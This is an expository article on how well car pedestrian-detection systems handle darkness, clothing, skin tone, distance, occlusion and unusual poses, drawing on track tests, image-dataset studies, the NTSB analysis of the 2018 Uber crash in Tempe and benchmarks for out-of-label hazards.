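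Night-time avoidance rose from zero to 60% in six years. High-visibility clothing barely changed the total because it had opposite effects on different cars. The Malibu and the Tesla did better when the mannequin wore it, while the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any run. By day the Accord stopped all ten times, whichever clothes the mannequin wore, so neither the clothing nor the darkness alone explains its complete failure.

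Five runs are too few to establish whether clothing affects any single car's braking. The Accord braked in three of its five night runs with standard clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If clothing made no difference, all three braking runs would still fall in the standard group about one time in twelve. The IIHS results make chance a less likely explanation, because the Honda CR-V in that study never slowed for a reflective jacket or strips. However, the cars and garments differed, and neither study identifies a shared cause.

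Kidd and Spivey used strips on black cloth, and they wondered whether strips on the brighter clothing of road workers would still let a detector recognise the human form. In AAA's test, three of the four cars did at least as well with such clothing as without it, and one no longer detected the pedestrian at all.

AAA's records show that darkness can delay a label as well as prevent it. With the mannequin in standard clothes, the Malibu gave its warning 17 to 20 metres away by day but only 9 to 15 metres away at night. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking as hard as dry asphalt allows needs a little over 6 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the brakes take effect. In two night runs the Malibu began braking at about 7 metres and hit the mannequin at 11 and 21 km/h. In another it began at 8.9 metres and stopped 1.2 metres short. A detector can therefore have a miss rate of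 zero and still detect a pedestrian too late to prevent a collision.

In daylight, the Tesla warned the driver in every run, but it never braked automatically when the mannequin wore standard clothes. AAA's drivers released the accelerator after each warning, and the electric motor slowed the car enough to avoid the mannequin in three runs out of five. In the other two, the car struck it at about 26 km/h. The warnings imply that the system had detected something in its path, so these collisions probably had more to do with when the system decides to brake than with a missing label.

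### Crashes at night

Crash records include pedestrians in all kinds of clothing. Research cited by Kidd and Spivey found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduces the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. AAA cites an estimate that 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. The 27% figure may therefore overstate the reduction in deaths, since the systems seem to help least in the conditions in which most pedestrians die.

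The crash research dates from 2022 and so describes older cars. IIHS introduced its first night test that year. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reported that only four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating of "superior", and that more than half earned a basic score or no credit. By January 2025, IIHS reported that carmakers were working on the problem in response to its ratings, which had begun to emphasise performance at night. AAA's results suggest that some have succeeded, but crash records from the newer cars are needed to confirm that the improvement extends to real roads.

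Those records do not separate the effect of darkness on the detector from its other effects. Drivers also see less at night, traffic may be faster, and pedestrians may be more likely to have been drinking. Image datasets allow a more direct comparison because researchers can check whether the detector finds each person they know is in an image.

### Darkness and skin tone in image datasets

Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these were relatively easy cases. In a later version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 18.8% of adults in daytime images and 37.7% at night. Miss rates for men and women were almost the same by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men,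 a statistically significant difference.

Miss rates differed far more between detectors than between these groups. At night, Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 7% of adults, while PRNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 73%. Li and colleagues could not measure false alarms reliably, so, as with the Subaru, a low miss rate alone does not prove better recognition. Part of the gap may arise because general detectors report more objects of every kind.

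The study's findings on skin tone changed between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports that detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by an average of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. Both versions use labels for the same 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. The later average combines opposite results. Three general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, while three of the four specialised detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often, by margins that could be due to chance.

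Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) began the debate with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, which also used BDD100K. They found that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the difference. In *New study finds AV tech less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians*, McGinnis (2020) puts the average gap at five points. Critics objected that the researchers had not tested the models and data that carmakers use. According to Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, these were not publicly available. The researchers also corrected the disparity by giving smaller groups more weight.

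*ICON²* (2023) argues that studies comparing detection across skin tones have lacked a consistent way to separate skin tone from other variables. For example, if the dark-skinned pedestrians in a dataset are farther from the camera, a detector will miss more of them even if skin tone has no effect. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used equal numbers of images for each skin tone. It found that a larger share of lighter-skinned people were detected, but there was no significant difference in a second measure, which reflects the detector's confidence. Detection was worse in darker images for every skin tone.

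The evidence for lower accuracy in darkness is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general effect of skin tone. Some researchers still treat the skin-tone gap as established. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), for instance, lists higher miss rates for darker skin among the known biases. The later results of Li and colleagues show that whether there is a gap depends on the detector, so developers would have to measure it for each one they use. These results don't rule out a gap, particularly in commercial systems that none of these studies tested.

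### Whether a standard mannequin makes detectors narrow

IIHS and AAA need a target that is the same in every run and that a car can hit safely. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes how a pedestrian mannequin should look to different sensors in its recommendation J3116. *Field Calibration of the Optical Properties of Pedestrian Targets* notes that committees of the International Organization for Standardization produced guidelines for pedestrian targets between 2018 and 2021. AAA's target represents an average man, 71 inches (180 cm) tall, with moving limbs. A detector that could tell mannequins from people would be useful when a car passes a shop window, but it would fail these tests.

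A mannequin of this kind serves as a definition of "pedestrian", as a dataset's annotation rules do. Kidd and Spivey argue that the requirements may encourage "narrow design" that limits performance on real roads. In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. A manufacturer can recreate the test and adjust its software until the car passes, and the score does not fall if the car fails to respond to a pedestrian in a reflective jacket.

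The evidence for this is mixed. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the earlier IIHS night test, yet it never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips. The Forester had earned "superior" and did well in almost every test. The Toyota Camry also earned "superior" in 2022, and AAA's 2025 Camry avoided the mannequin in every run in both outfits. Two cars are a small sample, and the two Camrys came from different model years, but these results suggest that a car with a top score on the standard mannequin can also detect people in other clothes. Neither study reports how the manufacturers trained or tuned their systems. A better test would compare how the same models respond to standard and unfamiliar clothing before and after a rating begins to count. If the mannequin makes detectors narrower, the difference in performance between the two outfits should grow.

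Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations add clothing that changes the mannequin's visibility and apparent shape. AAA likewise asks regulators to include high-visibility clothing and more night scenarios. Carmakers could tune their systems to a published list of outfits, so testers might instead choose some at random and reveal them only on the day of the test. They would still have to limit the number of combinations. Testing each of the 24 low-beam combinations in the IIHS study with three body sizes and four postures would produce 288 combinations, or up to 864 runs per car at three runs each.

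## Recognising people in different poses, at different distances and when partly hidden

The IIHS and AAA night tests used upright adult mannequins with nothing in front of them. A real pedestrian may be far enough away to cover only a few pixels, standing behind a parked van, or lying in the road after a fall. Most measurements of these effects come from collections of street images, in which researchers can sort thousands of people by size, visibility and posture.

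### Distance and size in the image

Light from a person's head and feet passes through the camera lens and lands at two points on the sensor. The person and their image form similar triangles, so the ratio of image height to focal length equals the ratio of body height to distance. With the focal length measured in pixels, this gives:

pixel height = focal length × body height / distance

The table applies the formula to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The child is about as tall as a five-year-old.

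| Distance | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 57 pixels | 37 pixels |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 60 m | 28 pixels | 18 pixels |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 11 pixels |

The farther a car travels before it stops, the farther away its detector must find people, and the smaller they appear in the image. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate this distance as v²/(2μg) + vt + 6 metres, where v is the car's speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, g gravitational acceleration and t the system's processing time per image. The 6 metres cover a safety margin and the length of the car ahead of its rear axle. For 30 km/h, a slippery road (μ = 0.3) and a processing time of 0.4 seconds, they arrive at 22 metres.

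At 60 km/h the same formula gives about 60 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, closer to that of dry asphalt, it gives about 30 metres. On the slippery road, the detector in the example therefore has to find an adult who appears 28 pixels tall or a child who appears 18 pixels tall.

Small figures are difficult because many networks shrink the image in stages. After a sixteenfold reduction, a 34-pixel-tall adult covers about two rows and less than one column of the resulting grid. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) filmed people in orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck and tested top-ranked detectors for city streets. One of these, RPN+BF, found 60% of large figures but only 16% of small ones, averaged over several false-alarm rates and standards of box accuracy. The researchers suggest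 that its first stage, which used only a low-resolution version of the image, may not have proposed small people as candidates. Their own detector, which examined a wide area around each candidate, found 48% of the small figures. For the smallest people, about 99% of what it processed was background, including cues such as shadows on the ground.

A longer lens also helps, but it narrows the view. A sensor 2,000 pixels wide covers 90 degrees with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but only 53 degrees with a focal length of 2,000. The distant adult appears twice as tall in the image, but the image may no longer include someone stepping off the kerb nearby. A sensor with smaller pixels avoids this trade-off, but it requires more computation and each pixel receives less light.

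Children are harder to detect than adults at the same distance. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites an earlier finding that detectors miss children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Size probably explains part of the difference, since the child in the table appears as tall in the image as an adult 1.5 times as far away.

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports track tests with child and adult mannequins. According to the Australian motoring site WhichCar, the cars hit a child darting out from between two parked cars in 89% of runs, and at 32 km/h they hit an adult crossing in daylight in 60%. The child was smaller, came out from behind an obstacle and left the car less time to react, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

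### People partly hidden

A parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs, and a crowd can hide most of the people at the back. The detector then receives pixels of the obstacle in place of the hidden parts, and these may resemble parts of something else. In a crowd, the detector's clean-up step can also cause it to miss more people.

Detectors usually produce several boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Engineers measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and Feifel and colleagues use a limit of 0.5. If two people have boxes of the same size and width w, and one box is shifted sideways by s, the overlap is (w − s)/(w + s), which exceeds 0.5 when s is less than a third of w. For boxes 60 centimetres wide, the software deletes one person's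 box whenever the sideways shift between the two, as seen from the car, is less than 20 centimetres.

A limit of 0.7 would reduce that distance to about 11 centimetres but leave more duplicate boxes around people who are alone. Losing one of two people in the same place matters little for braking, because the car brakes for the other. It matters more if the lost person then walks off in a different direction, because the tracker has no record of them. Some detectors lose people even before this step. In *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which presents a small detector for crowds, the baseline network tended to merge its responses to neighbouring people into a single blob.

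Researchers commonly measure the effect of occlusion with CityPersons, a set of pedestrian boxes drawn on the Cityscapes images. Its "reasonable" subset contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, and its "heavy" subset contains people of the same minimum height who are less than 65% visible. The table gives miss rates for four of the detectors that Feifel and colleagues list.

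| Detector | Reasonable subset | Heavy subset |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| PRNet (2020) | 10.8% | 53.3% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |

Even the best of these detectors had a miss rate nearly four times as high in the heavy subset. These miss rates are averages over nine threshold settings, which allow from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. At ten images a second, even the strictest setting would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds, before tracking removed any. If that were too often for a car to operate safely, the threshold would have to be stricter still, and the detector would miss even more people.

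The usual headline score covers only the reasonable subset, so it omits many of the people a car most needs to detect. Feifel and colleagues show a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle whom the subset excludes because it selects people only by the sizes of their boxes. The subset also excludes anyone less than 50 pixels tall. The paper's figures imply that, in Cityscapes images, a 1.7-metre adult falls below this limit beyond about 84 metres and a 1.1-metre child beyond about 54 metres. A detector could therefore have a perfect score and still miss every child at the distance where a car travelling at 60 km/h on the slippery road has to start braking.

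A detector tested in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) showed a similar pattern, missing 3% of fully visible pedestrians in KITTI and 27% of those who were largely hidden. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, so distance may explain some of the difference.

How often detectors miss a pedestrian also depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, a collection from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, mostly joints, and recorded whether each was visible. At a detection threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12 points for the wrists, elbows and shoulders and 5 points for the eyes, ears and nose. These differences suggest that the detectors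 depend heavily on legs, the part of the body a parked car is most likely to cover. They do not isolate the effect of a single joint, because whatever hides an ankle often hides the knee as well.

Occlusion can also make the system misjudge the distance of a person it has detected. A 1.7-metre adult at 20 metres is 85 pixels tall with the example camera. If a car hides the lower half and the system treats the remaining 42 pixels as the whole person, the size formula gives a distance of 40 metres. *Occlusion for Free* uses the disagreement between two ways of estimating distance from a single camera as a sign of occlusion. Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible person, this signal correctly identified the hidden one about 91% of the time, and it worked almost as well when comparing people at similar distances. A planner could use the signal to decide when to rely less on the estimated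 distance, but the 91% applies only to people the detector had already found.

### Unusual poses and wheelchair users

Posture affects detection even among people standing or walking. The detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by an average of 6.8 percentage points. They also missed people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or the back (by 6.3 points). People waiting at a kerb usually have their legs together, and people crossing the road usually appear side-on, so both disadvantages affect people likely to be in a car's path.

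Rarity in the data does not explain all of these gaps. The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though people with straight arms were three times as common in the images. A bent elbow may make the body's outline more distinctive, though the study did not test this.

Unusual poses such as lying down have a much larger effect. Pezzementi and colleagues recorded people falling, lying on the ground and climbing ladders, and compared them with people in more typical poses, which included crouching. RPN+BF detected 49% of people in typical poses and 14% in unusual ones. MS-CNN, another leading street detector, detected 60% and 19%. The researchers' own detector reached 63% and 41%.

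Detectors can miss people who are lying down partly because of the shape of the boxes they use. They often start from templates with fixed proportions, and for city streets Pezzementi and colleagues used templates whose width was 0.41 times their height. Someone lying across the road might fill a box 1.7 metres wide and 0.4 metres tall, which an upright template of any size would overlap by at most 18%. During training, a template that overlaps a labelled person by so little counts as an example of background, so an image of someone lying down would train such a network to report nothing there.

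The researchers added five templates for the orchards when they added images of unusual poses. RPN+BF used the same templates and still performed poorly, so suitable templates alone are not enough. The training images also mattered: the researchers' own detector found 13% of people in unusual poses when trained only on images from orange groves, 38% when trained only on images from apple orchards, and 41% when trained on both.

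There is less evidence about people pushing bicycles. Cityscapes annotators would label such a person by how they move, but the bicycle hides part of the legs and may cause a detector to label the person a cyclist. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) gathered 951 images of unusual road users by searching the web for terms such as "pedestrian fall". The images include people tripping, children running on the road and people handling bicycles or umbrellas. The collection can reveal failures but is too small to establish how often they occur in traffic.

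Researchers have often defined "pedestrian" in a way that leaves out wheelchair users, and the standard nuScenes test does the same. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, defines pedestrians as people who walk using their own power and explicitly excludes those in wheelchairs.

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) report that they knew of no public dataset showing people with a variety of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions, so they filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park. They then trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories. The best reached a mean average precision of 49.5%. Missed people, false alarms, wrong categories and inaccurate boxes all lower this score. Some categories are very similar, such as a person pushing an empty wheelchair and one pushing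 an occupied wheelchair, so the score greatly understates how often the detectors noticed that a person was there. The test was easy in other ways, because the volunteers were graduate students who shared three wheelchairs, and the cameras, mounted on poles 4 metres high, filmed everyone in the same place on the same day.

An earlier experiment suggests that wheelchair users are not inherently hard to recognise. In *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) trained five detectors on 2,000 web images with separate labels for children, elderly people, people with disabilities and everyone else. Most of the detectors did best on people with disabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest scored 0.68 for that class and 0.48 for "non-vulnerable" people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes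 helped. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the labels also required detectors to tell a person of 45 from one of 55, which is harder than identifying a wheelchair. A safety engineer would need to know how often a detector trained on ordinary street images misses a wheelchair user, and neither study measures this.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar images

Most benchmark scores come from test images recorded by the same cameras in the same cities as the training images. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) used this test and found that leading pedestrian detectors performed well on images from their own dataset but poorly on others. A general object detector not specially adapted to pedestrians transferred much better. The paper suggests that the pedestrian detectors had features,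 such as template shapes, tuned to popular benchmarks.

Detectors can transfer poorly even between similar sets of images. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) notes that they did not transfer well between CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, although the two have similar camera positions, image resolutions and locations. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested five specialised detectors that had learned from CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.25, their miss rates on EuroCity Persons ranged from 6% for Cascade R-CNN to 42% for MGAN, with CSP at 25%. These figures include heavily hidden people and use a single threshold, so they are not directly comparable with the CityPersons scores. Cascade R-CNN had also trained on other large collections, which gave it an advantage in this comparison if they included EuroCity images.

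Pezzementi and colleagues measured transfer more directly by changing only the training images for their detector. The table gives the percentage of people the detector found.

| Training images | Tested in orange groves | Tested in apple orchards |
|---|---|---|
| Orange groves only | 52% | 43% |
| Apple orchards only | 42% | 61% |
| Both | 59% | 66% |
| Both, plus city streets | 57% | 63% |

The detector's score fell by 9 to 19 percentage points when it was moved between orange groves and apple orchards, even though to a person the two look much more like each other than either looks like a street. Training on both kinds of orchard improved the results in each, while adding city images made them slightly worse. Adding orchard images to the city training, however, improved detection on city streets. The researchers suggest that the orchard images were more varied and so forced the detector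 to learn something more general.

An operational design domain defined as "urban roads in daylight" would not distinguish CityPersons from EuroCity Persons. Detectors perform differently on the two datasets, so the description omits some of the conditions that affect their performance.

### How the factors combine

Dividing clothing, light, distance, occlusion and pose into ten levels each would give 100,000 combinations. If the pedestrians in the EuroCity images in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* were spread evenly across these combinations, there would be just under two for each.

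They are not spread evenly. If the rarest level of each factor applies to 1% of people, and the factors are independent, two rare levels occur together in one person in 10,000, or about 19 people in that dataset. Three occur together in one person in a million, so the dataset would probably contain none. Someone in a reflective jacket lying behind a bush at dusk could easily be such a case.

Factors such as distance and occlusion are not independent in real data, which can make important combinations even rarer. For instance, hidden pedestrians in KITTI tend to be farther away. When *Occlusion for Free* grouped its detected pedestrians by distance, only 10 different people were both heavily hidden and 5 to 10 metres from the car, which put them among the people a car has the least time to avoid.

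A network does not necessarily need an example of every combination. If each factor affected detection separately, engineers could test 50 levels, ten for each factor, and calculate the rest. But in the track results, an outfit that improved detection under one level of light did not reliably do so under another, which is a reason to doubt that the factors act separately. Even if only some of the 100,000 combinations differ from the calculated results, engineers don't know in advance which ones.

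Software can fill some of the gaps by altering existing images, such as by darkening or blurring a picture, shrinking a figure or pasting a box over someone's legs. Turning a body in three dimensions is harder, because the original photograph doesn't show the surfaces that would come into view. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) argues that developers would need to collect a very large number of real images of unusual poses, which is impractical at the scale of the best networks' training sets. One of those sets had 300 million images. Computer models of people can supply any pose, but Liu and colleagues caution that simulated data often lack the complexity and diversity of real scenes.

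### What larger models and more data have changed

The clearest improvement is in pose, although the evidence comes from objects rather than people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object upright and rotated, without a background. For each image, people and models chose between two names, so guessing would give 50%. Five large vision networks averaged 99.6% for upright objects and 67.1% for rotated ones. People scored 98.9% on rotated objects with unlimited time.

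Another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified almost half of the rotated images, which made the test harder for machines. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations. On the rotated images that it had classified correctly, the five networks averaged 80%. The choice of images helps explain why this result differs from that of *Progress and limitations*, which found that very large networks trained on very large datasets were "quite robust" to unusual poses.

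Models trained on both images and text varied widely. On the rotated objects, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, close to the human result. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did so well. It may have used the two names to reconsider the image, or its training data may have been different. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are better evidence that the gap can close than of how large it is now. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 more recent models on a related skill. On average, they detected rotation 87.8% of the time, and the strongest were almost perfect, but they made systematic errors when estimating how far an object had turned.

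These results do not apply directly to cars. A car's detector has to find a person quickly in a cluttered scene, without being offered two possible answers. People in the experiment took two seconds on average when they had unlimited time, and a car at 60 km/h covers 33 metres in that time. When an image appeared for only 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8%, about the same as the vision networks'.

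Newer and larger networks have done less for people who are partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested two sizes of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025, both trained on the same collection of everyday images. At a threshold of 0.25, the larger version missed 18.9% of pedestrians and the smaller one 19.8%. A hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 33 percentage points for both. Further training on CityPersons reduced this increase to 21 points for the smaller version, but its overall miss rate at the same threshold rose to 22.9%. For Cascade R-CNN, an older design with more varied training, the increase was only 6 points. Suitable data therefore seem to help more than size, although the detectors also differ in design and the study did not compare their false alarms.

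Distance is easier to compensate for, because a camera with more pixels captures more detail of a distant figure. Recognition of unusual human poses is still poorly measured on real roads, and the results of the object experiments may not apply to people. Of the three factors, heavy occlusion has the weakest evidence of a solution. Detectors have improved at recognising partly visible people, but neither a larger network nor a sharper camera can detect light that an obstacle blocks. If a child is completely behind a parked van, no pixels show her, so a rule that makes the car slow down in time would have to refer to the van.

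## Danger as a relation between an object and a vehicle

A van parked at the kerb is a danger to a passing car if a child may run out from behind it. The van is no longer a danger once the car has stopped, although its class is still "van". Danger depends on the object, the car and what both will do over the next few seconds, but the notation danger(x) makes it look like a property of the object x alone.

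A car travelling at speed v must decelerate at v²/(2d) to stop within a distance d. If a pedestrian is in the lane 25 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop by braking gently, at 1.4 m/s². A car travelling at 70 km/h must brake at 7.6 m/s², close to the most that dry asphalt allows. The predicates pedestrian(x) and in_path(x) are true for both cars.

A fuller definition would treat danger as a relation between an object, a vehicle and a time. An object is dangerous to a vehicle if the two are likely to reach the same place at the same time, a collision would cause harm, and the vehicle has little room left to avoid it. To apply this definition, a system must estimate the object's position, motion and expected behaviour, and how severe an impact would be.

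| Part of the definition | Available without a class label | What a class label adds |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance and direction, from lidar or radar | The usual size of an object that is partly hidden |
| Motion | Speed and direction, from successive positions | Very little |
| Expected behaviour | A continuation of the present motion | Likely goals, and how suddenly the object can turn or stop |
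| Severity of impact | Size and closing speed | Likely weight and hardness, and whether a person would be hurt |

A label therefore matters most for estimating expected behaviour and severity, and even those estimates are rough. "Pedestrian" covers both a man waiting for a bus and a man running across the road, and a "cardboard box" may be empty or full of bricks.

### How labels determined the predicted path in Tempe

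On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road where there was no crosswalk. A human operator was supervising the car, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software had done.

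The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system used an object's label to predict its path. The system combined lidar, radar and camera data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The label determined the object's goal. For example, the system gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's previous locations, called its tracking history.

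Three features of this design affected the prediction for the woman:

- Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated it as static and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The system could predict a path from the person's observed speed, but only while it kept detecting them as a pedestrian.

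The table shows the main changes in the label and the prediction.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | not listed | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
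| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Judging by the recorded speeds, the woman was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not place her even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Both premises of the rule `danger(x) if pedestrian(x) and in_path(x)` were therefore false for about four seconds while she walked towards the car's lane.

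The lost tracking history was especially damaging because a system needs several positions to measure motion. Suppose each position may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. Two positions recorded a tenth of a second apart then give a speed that may be wrong by up to 2 m/s, which is more than walking pace. If they are a second apart, the error is at most 0.2 m/s. After each new label, the system had to start collecting positions again.

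The system detected the emergency while it still labelled the woman a bicycle, so it could detect the danger without the label "pedestrian". It needed to detect earlier that she was moving across the road. A correct and stable label would have helped, because the system could then have used her speed. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

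### Why the car did not stop

At 43 mph, or 19.2 m/s, a car covers about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Stopping from that speed at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s² takes 19.2²/(2 × 7), or about 26 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time even if full braking had begun at once.

The system also limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 39 metres to stop from 43 mph. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 48 metres from the woman and needed about 42 metres to stop within both limits. At that moment, however, the system expected a bicycle to continue along the next lane.

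The car did not brake hard during the last 1.2 seconds either. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. Full braking applied instantly 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph, but braking that built up at the permitted rate would have reduced it only to about 34 mph.

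The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. The crash shows how labels can distort a prediction, but the wrong labels were only one of several failures that led to the pedestrian's death.

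Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a revised version of the software. According to the company, that version classified the woman correctly when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began controlled braking with more than 4 seconds left.

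This simulation does not show how much the tracking history contributed. The new version included other changes and labelled her correctly, so it might have braked in time even if it had handled label changes the old way. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but this was in road tests at 25 mph or less.

### Hazards that belong to no known class

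Uber's "other" category let the software record an unfamiliar object but gave it no way to predict the object's movement. A deer or a loose tyre would have had the same label as the woman 5.2 seconds before impact. Researchers use the term "out-of-label hazard" for something dangerous that belongs to none of the classes a system was trained on.

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", introduced a benchmark for such hazards. It contains just over 200 dashcam videos showing kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary hazards such as cars and pedestrians. Entrants could not train on the videos. For each frame, their software had to detect whether the driver had started to react, identify the hazardous objects and name them.

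The organisers gave entrants a box around every candidate object, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector would notice the object. More than 10,000 of the boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. To discourage guessing, the organisers score hazard finding by dividing the number of correct choices by the number of real hazards or the number of objects chosen, whichever is larger. If a frame contains four objects and one is a hazard, choosing all four scores 0.25.

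*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the entry that came second among 32 teams. The table shows how several ways of choosing hazards scored on the videos used for the final ranking.

| Objects marked as hazards | Score |
|---|---|
| The object nearest the centre of the image | 0.221 |
| Every object | 0.355 |
| Every object except cars | 0.474 |
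| Every object outside a list of ordinary traffic classes | 0.535 |
| The same, without objects that barely move in the image | 0.570 |

The best method in the table used labels mainly to exclude ordinary traffic, so it could tolerate some mistakes. The classifier often called small or poorly lit vehicles "tank" or "cloud", so the team added those two classes to the list of ordinary traffic. But the method did not estimate whether an object would cross the car's path. It would ignore a bus pulling out in front of the car, possibly the most serious hazard in the scene, because buses are on the list.

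Naming the hazards was harder. The organisers' example program scored 0.009, and Picek and colleagues reached 0.162 with MOLMO, a vision-language model (one trained on both images and text). Scores were low partly because a description had to contain the official class name, so a sensible synonym could count as wrong. The team's overall score, averaged across the three tasks, was 0.518, compared with 0.573 for the winners.

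*Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) addresses the problem of synonyms with a revised version of the videos. People described the hazards in their own words, and software measured how similar in meaning a model's description was to theirs. This tests naming more fairly, but a car does not need to name an unfamiliar animal to brake for it.

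The follow-up benchmark, *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to treating danger as a relation. It combined the original videos with two other collections, for a total of about 700. Entrants had to estimate the time until a hazard or accident, judge whether the camera car was involved and how severe any crash was, and write a short report. They could also answer "no incident". Every video in the first competition contained a hazard, so its results could not show how often a system would raise an alarm during ordinary driving.

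### What vision-language models add

An ordinary detector must choose from a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model can describe an object in any words it has learned, which researchers call open-vocabulary recognition. It might identify a mattress on a motorway even if no developer had created a class for mattresses. Its output can also include uncertainty or a reason for caution, such as the possibility that the mattress will slide into the next lane.

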